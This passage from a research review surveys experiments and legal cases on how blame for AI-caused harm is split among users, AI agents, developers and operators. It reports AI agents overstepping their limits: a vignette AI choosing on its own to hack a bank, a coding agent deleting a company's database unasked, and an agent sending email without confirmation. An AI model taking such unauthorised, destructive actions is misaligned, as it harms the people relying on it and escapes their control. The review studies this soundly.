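The fourth study added the company that built the AI. In the version where Brown orders the hack, the developer knew from its own security tests that the system could suggest attacks on banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the version where the AI chooses the hack, the developer had failed to run adequate tests, which experts said could have revealed the problem beforehand.

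| Version | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hack | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| AI chooses the hack | 36 | 68 | 82 |

In both versions, onlookers blamed the developer heavily, and more than the AI, even though the developer was the furthest from the theft. Whether the developer had ignored its tests or failed to run them made no significant difference.

Adding the developer did not reduce blame on a user who had ordered the crime. Blame on a user who had only asked for money fell from 49.7 to 36.4, while blame on the AI fell by about 5 points, which was not statistically significant. Carro and Lagnado conclude that a new human party draws blame away from other humans but not from the AI. This finding is relevant to whether operators can shift blame to vendors, but it is fragile because the drop for the user was not significantly larger than the drop for the AI.

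Another weakness of the comparison is that the second study's story included a paragraph about Brown wanting the money for his political campaign, while the version with the developer left it out. The first study also left it out, and Brown's blame score there was 45. Compared with that score, his blame was about 9 points lower in the version with the developer, a difference that could easily be chance given how widely the answers varied. However, that version also has Brown go grocery shopping and leave the AI unsupervised, which should have made him look worse.

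### Splitting the AI into a language model and a tool

The fifth study comes closest to testing whether onlookers blame the model or the deployment. Half of its roughly 160 participants read that Brown ordered the hack, and half that the AI chose it. Both groups also learned that an AI agent has two components. A large language model, "such as ChatGPT", interprets the request and works out the steps. An "agentic tool" with access to the necessary resources then carries them out. In the story, the language model directs the tool to hack the bank, and the tool retrieves users' credentials and makes the transfers.

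| | User | Language model | Agentic tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame, user orders the hack | 92.9 | 48.1 | 49.7 |
| Blame, AI chooses the hack | 28.2 | 69.9 | 79.3 |
| Causing the losses, user orders the hack | 88.7 | 51.8 | 56.7 |
| Causing the losses, AI chooses the hack | 25.0 | 68.7 | 78.4 |

When Brown ordered the hack, participants did not blame the language model and the tool significantly differently. When the AI chose it, they blamed the tool, which handled the money, about 9 points more than the language model, which planned the theft. This difference was modest but statistically significant. Carro and Lagnado's explanation is that the tool was closer to the outcome, which matches Cheung's result for two humans.

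This finding doesn't clearly show that onlookers blame the deployment more than the model. The agentic tool executes actions, as a harness does, but the story describes it as acting "autonomously", which a harness doesn't do. Participants may have pictured a second AI with a will of its own. The story also treats the tool and its access to resources as one component, so the ratings can't distinguish blame for faulty software from blame for excessive permissions. Nobody in the story built the tool, granted it access or could have restricted it. The story also introduces two components but then describes "the AI" as taking the initiative, so it is unclear which one made the criminal choice.

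The effect on Brown was larger. When the AI chose the hack, describing the AI's components cut his blame from 49.7 to 28.2, although his actions were the same. This drop is more robust than the one in the study with the developer, because it is still sizeable when measured from the first study's 45. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people spread responsibility more widely when a story gives them more parties to rate. If so, a detailed technical account of an incident could reduce the blame placed on the operator simply by introducing more components.

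They also report that splitting the AI into a language model and a tool made it seem less of a cause, with its rating falling from 79.5 to 68.7. That comparison is doubtful because 68.7 is the rating for the language model alone, although they say in their appendix that they averaged the ratings of the two components. The average is about 73.5, and the tool alone scored 78.4, almost the same as the undivided AI. For blame, the average is 74.6, compared with 73.7 before the split, so splitting the AI did little to reduce the blame on it as a whole.

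### Why some experiments find less blame for machines

Studies of whether people blame machines more than humans appear to conflict. *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (Banks, 2025) summarises earlier work as showing that people generally blame AI more for similar behaviour. According to Carro and Lagnado, Stuart and Kneer found less blame for a robot than for a human or a corporation that made the same decision in a farming scenario, and Qiao and colleagues found roughly equal blame for humans and AI in a mental-health setting. However, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the Stuart and Kneer experiment as finding relatively similar blame.

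Much of the conflict between findings comes from what each experiment compares. Some experiments put a human and an AI in the same event, usually doing different things, while others give them the same role in separate stories. The two methods gave opposite results for the bank hack. Participants blamed the AI more than the user beside it, but less than a human in its place. Experiments on car crashes also disagree, and Nguyen and colleagues likewise attribute the direction of the difference to the comparison used. An operator's dispute with a vendor resembles the first type of experiment, since nobody is asking whether a human engineer would have deserved more blame for the same command.

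The task matters because people may expect different things of machines in different jobs. Malle and colleagues found that, in moral dilemmas, people blamed robots more than humans for refusing to harm one person to save several. People may see such a refusal as decent in a human but as a malfunction in a robot. Their expectations would not differ in this way for robbing a bank, which is forbidden to everyone.

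Findings on autonomy are also mixed. *Who is responsible?* (2025), a study of robot errors, cites an experiment in which participants held human, computer and robot partners more responsible when they saw less agency in them, but notes that other research found the opposite. The bank-hack studies also support the opposite finding, possibly because they changed what the AI decided in the story, whereas a rating of perceived agency captures a general impression of what kind of thing the partner is. Someone could think an AI has little agency overall and still blame it heavily for a choice it clearly made.

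The survey format probably raises the AI's blame ratings too. Banks interviewed 28 non-experts about language models. More of them brought up problems when she asked for their general opinions than when she had asked what the systems were. But a smaller share of those problems were things the AI did, and a larger share were about technologists, users or wider conditions. When a questionnaire includes a scale labelled "AI", everyone rates the AI, including people who would never have mentioned it.

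### From a deliberate theft to an accidental deletion

Like the AI in the basic story, a coding agent that wipes a database picks a harmful method that nobody asked for. The bank-hack results suggest that onlookers will blame it much more than they would blame an agent that was told to run the deletion. They also suggest that the wording of a report affects blame. The OECD's entry on PocketOS attributed the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision", so a reader who knows only that description has the version of events in which AI attracts the most blame.

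The blame ratings for hacking a bank probably don't apply to accidental damage. The hack was an intentional crime, so in the Path Model people judge the AI's reasons, and it had no acceptable ones. For accidental data loss, they instead consider whether the AI had a duty to prevent it and was able to. People blame accidents less than intentional harm, so ratings in the seventies are likely too high for an agent that deleted the wrong volume while trying to fix an error.

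The ratings may understate how much onlookers would blame an operator. Brown is an ordinary customer of a product that millions of people use. He doesn't choose the AI's permissions, store its credentials or keep backups, and the money he puts at risk belongs to strangers. Crane made choices of that kind and was also among the victims. Participants also read that investigators had confirmed every detail, whereas onlookers to the PocketOS case had to guess at disputed facts about tokens and approval settings.

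The best evidence of how onlookers treat negligence is how participants in the fourth study rated the developer. It had not intended any theft, but it had a duty to test its product and the means to do so, and participants gave it around 80 for blame. They might blame an operator who ignored a clear warning about backups to a similar degree. Yet they gave Brown only 36, although he had left the AI unsupervised while he went shopping. The developer had set the duty to supervise and had an interest in doing so, and participants may have thought it unreasonable. The study had no version in which Brown stayed at his desk, so it can't show how much his absence affected the blame he received. Carro and Lagnado did not vary permissions or backups, although Nguyen and colleagues included an accidental loss of data among the cases they put to mock jurors.

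## Where blame goes when the AI cannot be held liable

An AI system is not a legal person, so in American civil courts it cannot be a defendant, carry legal fault or pay damages. Jurors who think a model caused a loss must assign its share of the fault to a person or a company. Verdict forms don't list the AI, so researchers can't tell from real verdicts whether jurors would have blamed it, or who took that blame instead. Nguyen and colleagues studied this by asking mock jurors to divide the fault twice, first with the AI as an option and then without it.

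### Taking the AI off the verdict form

The 199 mock jurors were American adults from Prolific with at least a bachelor's degree. They first learned a simplified legal test, under which an action counts as fault if it showed a lack of reasonable care, if the harm would probably not have happened without it, and if that kind of harm was foreseeable. Each then judged two of four invented cases, all involving a loss of $100,000:

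- **Fake kidnapping:** A fan posts fake recordings of an influencer's voice, one of them made with AI, and a scammer uses one to extort money from her husband.
- **Weight-loss plan:** A man with a kidney condition follows an AI diet plan and a friend's advice to fast, ignoring the plan's warning to see a doctor.
- **Leaked manuscript:** An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduces long excerpts for other users.
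- **Data loss:** An AI system deletes a shop's records while fixing another business's website.

The data-loss case resembles the PocketOS deletion. The shop owner manages a server he shares with a restaurant owner and ignores two emails from the server company recommending backups and clear labels. The restaurant owner gives the AI the password and asks it to fix his slow website, without mentioning the shop's data. The AI finds the server full and deletes older records without asking.

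In these cases, the "deployer" is the company that built and provides the AI, and the "user" is the person who directs it, so an operator like PocketOS would be a user. The victim is always someone else. Because one company both builds the AI and runs the service, the experiment can't show how jurors would divide fault between a model's developer and the maker of a harness.

In the first round, participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the provider, the user and the AI. Of the 190 who passed a comprehension check on both of their cases, 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one. In the two cases where the provider had helped to cause the harm, the AI received some fault in 39.6% of answers about the manuscript and 37.1% of answers about the data loss. The figures for the other two cases were 15.6% for the kidnapping and 9.5% for the diet.

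In the data-loss story, one participant gave the AI 65% of the blame because it had deleted the data "without checking with anyone first", and thought the provider had not been directly involved. Another gave the AI 35%, but reasoned that it could delete files only if the provider's settings allowed it to. Participants who attributed more planning or feelings to the AI systems they used themselves did not blame the AI in the story much more or less than others did.

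### Two measures of blame leakage

Before the second round, participants learned that the AI could not bear legal fault, and they then divided the 100% among the other three parties. Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for blame that moves from the AI to the user or the victim instead of the provider. Their two measures of leakage define zero leakage differently.

The absolute measure assumes that the provider should take over the AI's whole share. If *a* is the AI's share in the first round and Δ is the change in a party's share between rounds, then:

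absolute leakage = Δ(victim) + Δ(user) = *a* − Δ(provider)

The proportional measure assumes that the AI simply drops out and the other shares grow in proportion until they total 100. A party that started with a share *s* would then end up with 100*s* / (100 − *a*). If E is a party's actual second share minus that figure, then:

proportional leakage = E(victim) + E(user) = −E(provider)

Participants P167, P099 and P033 gave the same first answer about the manuscript, assigning 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the provider, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI, but they gave three different second answers when the AI could not be held liable. With no absolute leakage, the AI's 15% would all move to the provider, giving 10% to the victim, 55% to the provider and 35% to the user. With no proportional leakage, it would be divided in proportion to the other parties' first shares, giving them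 about 11.8%, 47.1% and 41.2%, respectively.

| Second answer | Victim | Provider | User | Absolute leakage | Proportional leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P167 | 10 | 55 | 35 | 0 | −7.9 |
| P099 | 12 | 47 | 41 | 8 | 0.1 |
| P033 | 25 | 30 | 45 | 25 | 17.1 |

P167 moved the AI's whole share of the blame to the provider, which is more than the provider's proportional part, so the second measure is negative. P099 kept the proportions among the remaining parties the same, so 8 points leaked by the absolute measure and almost none by the second. P033 reduced the provider's share even though there was one fewer party to blame, so blame leaked by both measures.

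Participants had given the AI some fault in 97 answers. Allowing for rounding and small deviations, blame leaked in 71 of them (73%) by the absolute measure. It went to the user alone in 31, the victim alone in 23 and both in 17. By the proportional measure, blame leaked in 26 of 95 answers (27%). This measure excludes two answers that had given the AI all the fault, because they had no other shares to scale up. The measures differ because of answers like P099's, in which the user and victim gained no more than rescaling would give them.

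Only a quarter of the answers blamed the AI, so proportional leakage occurred in about 7% of all answers. Some of it may also be participants changing their minds, because no group answered twice with the AI still available as an answer. Accidental changes are less likely, though, because participants could see their earlier answers.

### An employee or a bankrupt defendant

The choice between the two measures depends on what the AI most resembles in law. An employer is usually liable for all the fault a jury assigns to an employee acting on the job. In *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), a Pennsylvania jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer, and the court held the employer liable for the combined 64%. If the AI is like the provider's employee, the absolute measure is the right one.

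When a defendant is bankrupt, however, American courts that reassign its share usually divide it in proportion to the remaining parties' fault. In a 1983 California case, parties who were 10% and 40% at fault ended up with 20% and 80% of the liability. If the AI is like a bankrupt defendant, P099 did what a court would do, and only the 27% still needs an explanation.

The employee comparison could also hurt operators. Nguyen and colleagues suggest holding a company that uses an AI agent to the same standard as one that hires a person for the same task. Otherwise, companies could escape liability by replacing staff with software. PocketOS had given its agent a programmer's job. If the rental firms sued, a court that accepted this comparison might treat PocketOS as the employer and assign it the AI's whole share of the blame.

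### The nearest human

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can also be blamed for an automated system's failure when they had little control over the system. Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone because they protect the system by absorbing the blame, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct display of the relevant water level. The available readings misled the operators into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Early headlines blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that focusing on them drew attention away from the badly designed control room and from managers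 who had put off fixing a pipe that had caused trouble for weeks.

Blame leakage to a user does not by itself establish a moral crumple zone. It shows that the user's share of the blame rose when the AI was no longer an option, but Elish's concept also requires that the person had too little control to deserve the blame. An employee who has to approve a stream of agent commands without the time or knowledge to judge them would fit her description well. Crane fits it less well, because PocketOS decided where to keep its token and whether to keep a recent backup elsewhere. Leaked blame also does not always go to the person closest to the AI. In almost a quarter of the answers that had blamed the AI, it went only to the victim.

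### Crashes with two drivers

Elish chose accidents that illustrate her idea, so they can't show how common the pattern is. Experiments on partly automated cars test her idea more directly. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine, et al., 2020), participants rated blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100 for hypothetical crashes that killed a pedestrian. In the main versions, a human and a machine shared control, with one driving and the other monitoring.

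When the driver was on a safe course and the monitor wrongly took over, participants mainly blamed the monitor, whether human or machine. They blamed the human more than the machine when both were at fault because the driver made a mistake and the monitor failed to correct it. The gap was about 17 points in the first two studies but only 2.6 points in the last, in which a representative sample of 2,000 Americans read realistic newspaper articles. The direction of the effect is therefore well supported, but the effect may be small outside the laboratory.

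The machine also received less blame when a human was present. In the second study, a machine that failed to avoid the pedestrian received a blame score of 75.6 when it was the car's only driver, 59.5 when a human was monitoring it and 48.5 when the human was driving and the machine was monitoring. This matches Elish's prediction that a nearby human absorbs blame.

*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that people blamed a machine more than a human for the same driving mistake. This is compatible with the earlier result because each car had only one driver, so nobody else was in control to share the blame.

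An agent that deletes a database under an operator's supervision is most like a car that drives itself while a human monitors it. The car studies suggest that onlookers who think both made mistakes will blame the operator more than the agent. If they think only the agent made a mistake, they will probably put most of the blame on it, as they did in the bank-hack story where Brown had only asked for money. An operator may therefore gain more from showing that they took reasonable care than from proving that the model behaved badly. The comparison is loose, because a driver has seconds to react, while an operator's mistakes often date from when they set up permissions or backups.

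Awad and Levine conclude that juries may be too lenient on manufacturers when both the driver and the car are at fault, and that government may have to set safety standards instead. A jury has since decided such a case.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using its driver-assistance system, Autopilot. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV.

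Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame, and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers" (Carscoops). McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, while Tesla reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial (Autoblog, *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*). In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33% (Marquette Law School, 2025). Tesla's share of the roughly $129 million in compensatory damages was about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and don't have to match its share of the fault.

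The split fits the experiments, since the jurors blamed both sides but blamed the human more. The award doesn't fit the prediction that juries would put too little pressure on manufacturers. One verdict can't settle the matter, and it can't show blame leakage, because the jurors had no option to blame Autopilot itself. They also heard evidence about Tesla's conduct that a short invented story leaves out.

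In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that a jury that held the driver primarily responsible had no basis for punishing Tesla so heavily. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, which would be about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also filed a brief against the verdict in July, lists the appeal as pending.

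### What "the model did it" is worth to an operator

An operator sued by customers over lost data might argue that the AI was to blame. The AI cannot pay, so to shift any of the cost, the operator would have to show that the provider was careless or its product defective. The Benavides jury found a provider partly at fault but assigned two-thirds of the fault to the driver. In the mock-juror experiment, removing the AI raised the user's share of the blame by more than the tolerance in about half of the answers that had blamed the AI.

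The argument is also risky for an operator suing the provider over its own data. The operator is both user and victim, so any blame that shifts from the AI to either role reduces its claim. In the data-loss case, participants assigned the shop owner an average of 41% of the fault when they could no longer assign any to the AI, even though he had not set the AI to work. An operator who neglected backups and also directed the agent could expect a larger share.

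The next table shows what could happen if the user and victim in the manuscript example were one operator who had lost $100,000, and jurors added the two shares. Many US states reduce an injured party's compensation in proportion to its own fault, and some of them deny compensation entirely if that fault reaches 50%. A few states deny it if the injured party has any fault at all.

| Second answer | Operator's fault | Compensation with no bar | With a 50% bar | If any fault bars payment |
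|---|---|---|---|---|
| P167 | 45% | $55,000 | $55,000 | $0 |
| P099 | 53% | $47,000 | $0 | $0 |
| P033 | 70% | $30,000 | $0 | $0 |

P099 only rescaled the shares, but under a 50% bar even this would make the operator lose the entire claim. Mock jurors do not assign shares precisely enough for such cut-offs to be safe. The factors in the Path Model of Blame usually predicted which of two parties would get more fault. But when a participant judged two parties alike on every factor, the parties' shares were within 10 points of each other in only 37% of pairs.

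Few participants adjusted the fault to get the payment they thought fair. In a third round, Nguyen and colleagues explained the rules on payment and showed participants what each division of fault would cost. Among those who learned about a rule with a cut-off, only 10 of 258 answers crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. One participant repeated the same reasons but lowered the shop owner's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to restore the owner's compensation.

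The law can also make a party pay for more than its own fault. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the full compensation from any one defendant who is partly at fault. Nguyen and colleagues want this rule for companies and users that carelessly provide or use generative AI, so that victims can still be compensated when a user has no money. A careless operator with money could then have to pay the provider's share too. The rule would not help where blame falls only on the victim.

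Strict product liability is even further from the mock jurors' test, because a company can owe compensation without having been careless. The European Union's new directive extends it to software, including AI, released from 9 December 2026 onward. No US state has adopted such a rule specifically for AI. The directive would be of little use to a company like PocketOS, though, because only individuals can claim compensation under it and it doesn't cover damage to data used for professional purposes.

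Contracts may matter more than any of these rules. The people Tesla's car hit had not agreed to any terms with Tesla, but PocketOS was a customer of both Cursor and Railway, and Cursor's 2025 terms made the user bear the risk of relying on its AI. When one business causes another a purely financial loss, American courts also often let the contract between them decide who bears it, so an operator may never get to argue before a jury that the model was at fault.

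## How operators judge failures of agents they set up themselves

Unlike mock jurors and survey participants, operators are involved in the events they judge, and their own choices may have contributed to the damage, so they could judge it differently. Operators also differ in whom they blame. Jer Crane mostly blamed his suppliers, while Alexey Grigorev mostly blamed himself.

### Why operators and onlookers might disagree

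Self-serving bias is the tendency to credit oneself for success and blame outside causes for failure. In *Is There a Universal Positivity Bias in Attributions?* (2004), Mezulis and colleagues combined 266 studies and found that people attributed good events to themselves more than bad ones, by a large average margin of 0.96 standard deviations. The gap was much smaller in Asian samples (0.30) than in American ones (1.05).

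Psychologists disagree about the reason. Miller and Ross argued in 1975 that much of the pattern can be explained without a self-protective motive. People usually intend and expect to succeed, so they see success as the result of their own efforts and failure as the result of outside interference. An operator who expected an agent to work might blame it for a failure only because the failure was unexpected.

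Jones and Nisbett proposed in 1971 that people explain their own behaviour by their situation and other people's by their character. *The Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Attribution* (Malle, 2006) found almost no such difference on average across 173 studies, with estimates between −0.016 and 0.095 standard deviations. The expected difference appeared for negative events but reversed for positive ones, as self-serving bias would predict. Operators may well be easier on themselves than onlookers would be after an agent deletes something, but there is little support for a general rule that people see their own situation more clearly.

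How close people are to a failure could also affect how they judge it. Banks cites research in which people judged moral violations more severely, and gave less weight to context, when the events were remote from their own lives. Operators might therefore pay more attention than onlookers to details such as a badly labelled token.

Defensive attribution is a reaction to accidents that could happen to oneself. Blaming whoever caused a serious accident makes it seem avoidable, but people who could end up in the same position have a reason to be lenient. Burger's 1981 meta-analysis of 22 studies found a weak overall tendency to hold people more responsible for severe accidents than for mild ones, but participants who resembled the person at fault tended to assign less responsibility when the accident was severe. Developers who run agents themselves might therefore blame Crane less than other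 readers would. Customers of a faulty product lack that reason to be lenient with its maker, and *The Antecedents and Consequences of Defensive Attributions in Product-Harm Crises* (2010) links greater perceived severity to more blame on the company.

### Blaming a computer for one's own result

Moon and Nass (1998), in *Are Computers Scapegoats?*, had 80 people work with a computer and varied whether the outcome was good or bad, how much control the user had, and whether the computer's "personality" resembled the user's. People with a similar computer blamed it less and themselves more after a failure than people with a dissimilar one, and gave it more of the credit after a success. Users with more control took more responsibility for both good and bad results, which suggests that an operator who chose every permission would find it harder to blame the model than one who accepted the defaults.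 The study had ten people in each of its eight conditions, so it could detect only fairly large effects.

In *Don't Blame the Computer* (2003), Moon found that sharing personal information with a computer, like being similar to it, made people less inclined to blame it for a bad result. Operators who talk to an agent all day might likewise be slower to blame it, though nobody seems to have tested this with coding agents.

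Later results were less consistent. Serenko (2007), in *Are interface agents scapegoats?*, ran an experiment with 202 users of Microsoft Office and found that they did not always take credit for success and blame the software's assistant for failure. Jia, Wu and Sundar (2022), in *Do We Blame it on the Machine?*, sent 31 students on a treasure hunt with a phone app as their teammate, then told them at random that they had ranked 1st or 68th out of 74. The ranking had no significant overall effect on how they assigned responsibility. But with so few students, the experiment could easily have missed a real bias. It also measured responsibility indirectly, by asking whether the app had acted deliberately and whether the student had felt in control.

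The machine's perceived autonomy affects blame more consistently. Serenko compared assistants with different degrees of autonomy, from a help menu to an agent that offered advice in real time. Users gave the more autonomous assistants more blame for failure and more credit for success. In *Who Should I Blame?* (2006), Kim and Hinds varied a robot's autonomy and whether it explained its behaviour. People working with the more autonomous robot gave it more credit and blame, and gave themselves and the other participants less. Explanations reduced the blame on other participants but not on the robot, so clearer logs might reduce how much operators blame their colleagues but not how much they blame the agent.

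The same trade-off appears even when nothing goes wrong. Christoforakos, Borodkow and Diefenbach (2020), in *Who gets the fame, who is to blame?*, had 266 people design a birthday card with software. Those who saw the software as more autonomous held it more responsible for the card (a correlation of 0.39) and themselves less (−0.35). These are correlations, so people who disliked their card may have decided afterwards that the software had been in charge. Giving the software a friendly avatar did not change how responsible people held it.

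### Judging oneself and somebody else for the same act

Operators' judgments are easier to compare with onlookers' when both judge the same event. Dong and Bocian (2023), in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, asked 391 Americans to imagine that either they or a stranger called Alex had set a self-driving Tesla to its "Assertive" mode, and that the car then hit a pedestrian. This resembles an operator's position, because a person chose a risky setting and the machine then acted on its own.

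Participants gave themselves −32.6 and Alex −36.0 on a scale from −50 (very bad, or a lot of blame) to 50, a gap of only about a sixth of a standard deviation. The analysis also appears to treat each participant's two ratings as coming from different people, which would make the result look more certain than it is. Participants rated the car as slightly more capable of perceiving and acting when they owned it. Dong and Bocian take this as a sign that people shift responsibility to AI to excuse themselves, but they did not ask participants how much blame the car deserved.

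Their second study, with 587 people, produced larger gaps. Participants imagined that they or a stranger had asked an AI adviser whether it was ethical to keep $8 of a $10 sum and give $2 to a partner, and had then done so.

| The AI's advice | Rating of oneself | Rating of a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| The split is ethical | −11.6 | −20.8 |
| The split is unethical | −18.2 | −12.9 |

People judged themselves less harshly when the AI had approved their choice and more harshly when it had advised against it. An operator might similarly feel less at fault for granting a broad permission that the agent had recommended, and more at fault for granting one despite a warning. This extrapolates a long way from an invented game about ten dollars, but warnings are common in software, and The Daily WTF emphasized the one PocketOS had missed.

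*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 participants in total. Participants read about an error made by a bank's loan team, which consisted of a person and either an AI system or a colleague. They weren't told which member had caused the error. They divided responsibility on a slider from 0 (entirely the teammate's) to 100 (entirely the person's). In the last study, some participants imagined being that person, while others read about an employee called Jo.

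| Responsibility given to | With an AI teammate | With a human teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Oneself | 55.6 | 45.3 |
| Jo | 64.1 | 55.1 |

From both viewpoints, working with an AI rather than a human colleague raised the person's share of responsibility by 9 or 10 points. Participants paired with an AI still gave themselves 8.5 points less than they gave Jo. That gap was about the same with a human teammate (9.8 points), so the AI neither removed people's leniency towards themselves nor clearly added to it. Nyilasy and colleagues conclude that the effect of working with an AI is strong enough to override self-serving bias, but their figures support only the narrower claim that participants accepted more responsibility alongside an AI than alongside a colleague.

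This is compatible with Dong and Bocian's finding that people judge themselves more gently than strangers. It is harder to reconcile with *Following wrong suggestions* (2019), in which participants blamed themselves less for following a computer's bad advice than a person's. An adviser's mistake may feel more separate from one's own than a teammate's mistake does. The experiment was also preliminary and found no significant difference in the other negative emotions it measured.

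Nyilasy and colleagues attribute their effect partly to perceived autonomy. In their second study, where all participants judged somebody else, the belief that the AI was less free than the human statistically accounted for 5.3 points of a 12.2-point effect. They suggest that giving an AI broad authority could reverse the effect. A loan system that processes applications alongside a clerk may look tightly constrained, while a coding agent that finds a token and decides to delete a volume looks much freer. In Carro and Lagnado's study, onlookers did blame the AI more than its user when the AI itself chose the crime.

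The averages also hide a lot of disagreement. In the first of the loan studies, the share of responsibility people assigned themselves had a standard deviation of 33 points with an AI teammate and 24 with a human one. The next two studies also found a wider spread with the AI. People seem to agree less about how to share responsibility with a machine than with a colleague. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) cites a similar finding that people tend to share responsibility for good outcomes but blame a single party for bad ones, sometimes the human and sometimes the AI, so Crane and Grigorev could both be typical.

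### Delegation regret

All of these people judged imagined errors, simple software or the result of a game. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) is the closest experiment with a modern agent. Twenty computer science students at Virginia Tech used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands, edit files and send messages, for five everyday tasks. The researchers set up the agent and supplied made-up documents and a test email account. After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5 on several measures and described the most confusing or risky part.

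In one task, students asked OpenClaw to draft and send an email to a professor, and it sent the email without showing them a draft. Average trust was 3.10 for this task, compared with 3.80 to 3.95 for the others, and students' wish for the agent to ask before acting was 4.65, compared with 2.40 to 2.85. All 20 students mentioned the missing confirmation step, although most thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret, meaning that the user is unhappy because the agent went beyond what they would have authorised, not because it did the job badly.

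Delegation regret is relevant to blame because the students had arguably authorised the action. One student acknowledged this ("Even though I prompted OpenClaw to send the email once written") but said a guardrail should still have stopped it until a person had reviewed the draft. The student was faulting a missing safeguard, which belongs to the harness or its configuration, rather than a bad decision by the model.

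OpenClaw caused a smaller surprise in the scheduling task by also saving a file that nobody had asked for. Eight students remarked on the file, even though the schedule was useful.

The experiment does not show whom the students blamed, because nothing was lost and they were not asked who was at fault. The researchers did not measure regret on a scale but inferred it from comments and from the wish for approval. Asking people for the riskiest part of a task also invites them to name a missing safeguard. The email task also had the lowest success rating (3.70, against at least 4.30 for the rest), so the quality of the email may explain some of the fall in trust.

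*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) looks at a wider range of delegation failures, which it defines as departures from what users expect of an agent. That definition includes failures that disappoint users but cause no damage, and it does not specify whether users think the model, the harness or their own instructions caused the problem.

### What pushes an operator each way

Researchers have tested only some of the likely influences on operators, and mostly with older technology.

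| Influence | Likely to increase blame on | Evidence from people judging their own results |
|---|---|---|
| Having written the prompt | The operator | None that isolates it |
| Having granted the access | The operator | Indirect: users with more control take more responsibility |
| Professional norms | The operator | One study of programmers, with no failure |
| Hindsight | The operator | None with AI agents |
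| A broken explicit instruction | The model | None that isolates it |
| Apparent autonomy | The model | Several experiments, before modern agents |
| Threat to reputation | The model or a supplier | Indirect and mixed |

The evidence on professional norms comes from a study by Seo, Deldari and Mentis, summarised in Camargo's *It Is Not My Code Anymore* (2026). As an AI wrote more of the code, the 30 participants felt less ownership of it and attributed more of it to the AI, but they remained about as willing to be accountable for it in a live system. A programmer might therefore say that the model wrote the faulty command and still accept that preventing the damage was their job. However, accepting accountability is easier before an outage than during one, and Camargo points out that the research does not cover what people do after a failure.

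Hindsight could make operators harsher on themselves, because people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. An access token that can delete everything looks like an obvious danger once an agent has used it to delete data. But onlookers know the outcome too, so hindsight may make both groups blame the operator more without making operators harsher on themselves than onlookers are.

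A model's failure to follow an instruction is probably the most natural reason to blame it. In the real coding sessions that Tang and colleagues collected, this was the most common cause assigned to developers' complaints. However, a complaint typed to an agent isn't a considered judgment of fault. The instruction can also count against the operator. Someone who wrote "never delete production data" had foreseen the danger, so by the reasoning of the Path Model, they might deserve more blame for leaving the agent able to delete the data.

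The role of reputation is harder to assess. Jia and colleagues cite work suggesting that self-serving bias is stronger when other people are watching, when the person chose freely and when their self-image is at stake. *Self-consciousness and bias in social interaction* reports more bias among people who are especially aware of how they appear to others. In the third loan study, Nyilasy and colleagues tested threat to self-worth directly. Participants did not feel significantly more threatened when working with an AI than with a colleague, but those who felt more threatened took less responsibility. Their responsibility ratings were about 2 points lower out of 100 for each additional point of threat on a seven-point scale.

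Based on these findings, we would expect Crane, whose company's reputation was at stake, to blame others. The findings fit Grigorev less well, because he blamed himself in public. Admitting and explaining a mistake may help the reputation of someone who teaches technical skills more than blaming a tool would.

### The missing study

No published study appears to have measured whom operators blame after an agent they set up does them real damage. Such a study would need operators who made real choices, a loss they cared about and a known cause.

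Researchers could hire working developers for a week-long project and have them write an agent's instructions and decide on backups. Some developers would also choose the agent's permissions, while others would receive the same permissions ready-made. Near the end, some agents would delete part of the work, and others would finish normally. The researchers would secretly keep a copy and restore the work after interviewing the developers. To separate the effect of choosing permissions from other influences, they would also vary whether the instructions forbade deletion and whether developers had to explain the loss to a client or only in private.

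Each developer would have a matched onlooker, who would read the same log and settings. Both would explain the loss in their own words before seeing any rating scales, so that the scales couldn't influence whom they blamed. They would then rate how much they blamed the model, the harness, the infrastructure provider and the operator separately, because a single slider between two parties can't show that someone blames both heavily.

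The comparison would need roughly 120 operators and 120 onlookers to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap about as large as the 8.5 points in the loan study, assuming answers varied as much as they did there. Testing each influence separately would take more participants. The researchers could also replay the deletions with a different model or narrower permissions to see whose account of the cause was more accurate.

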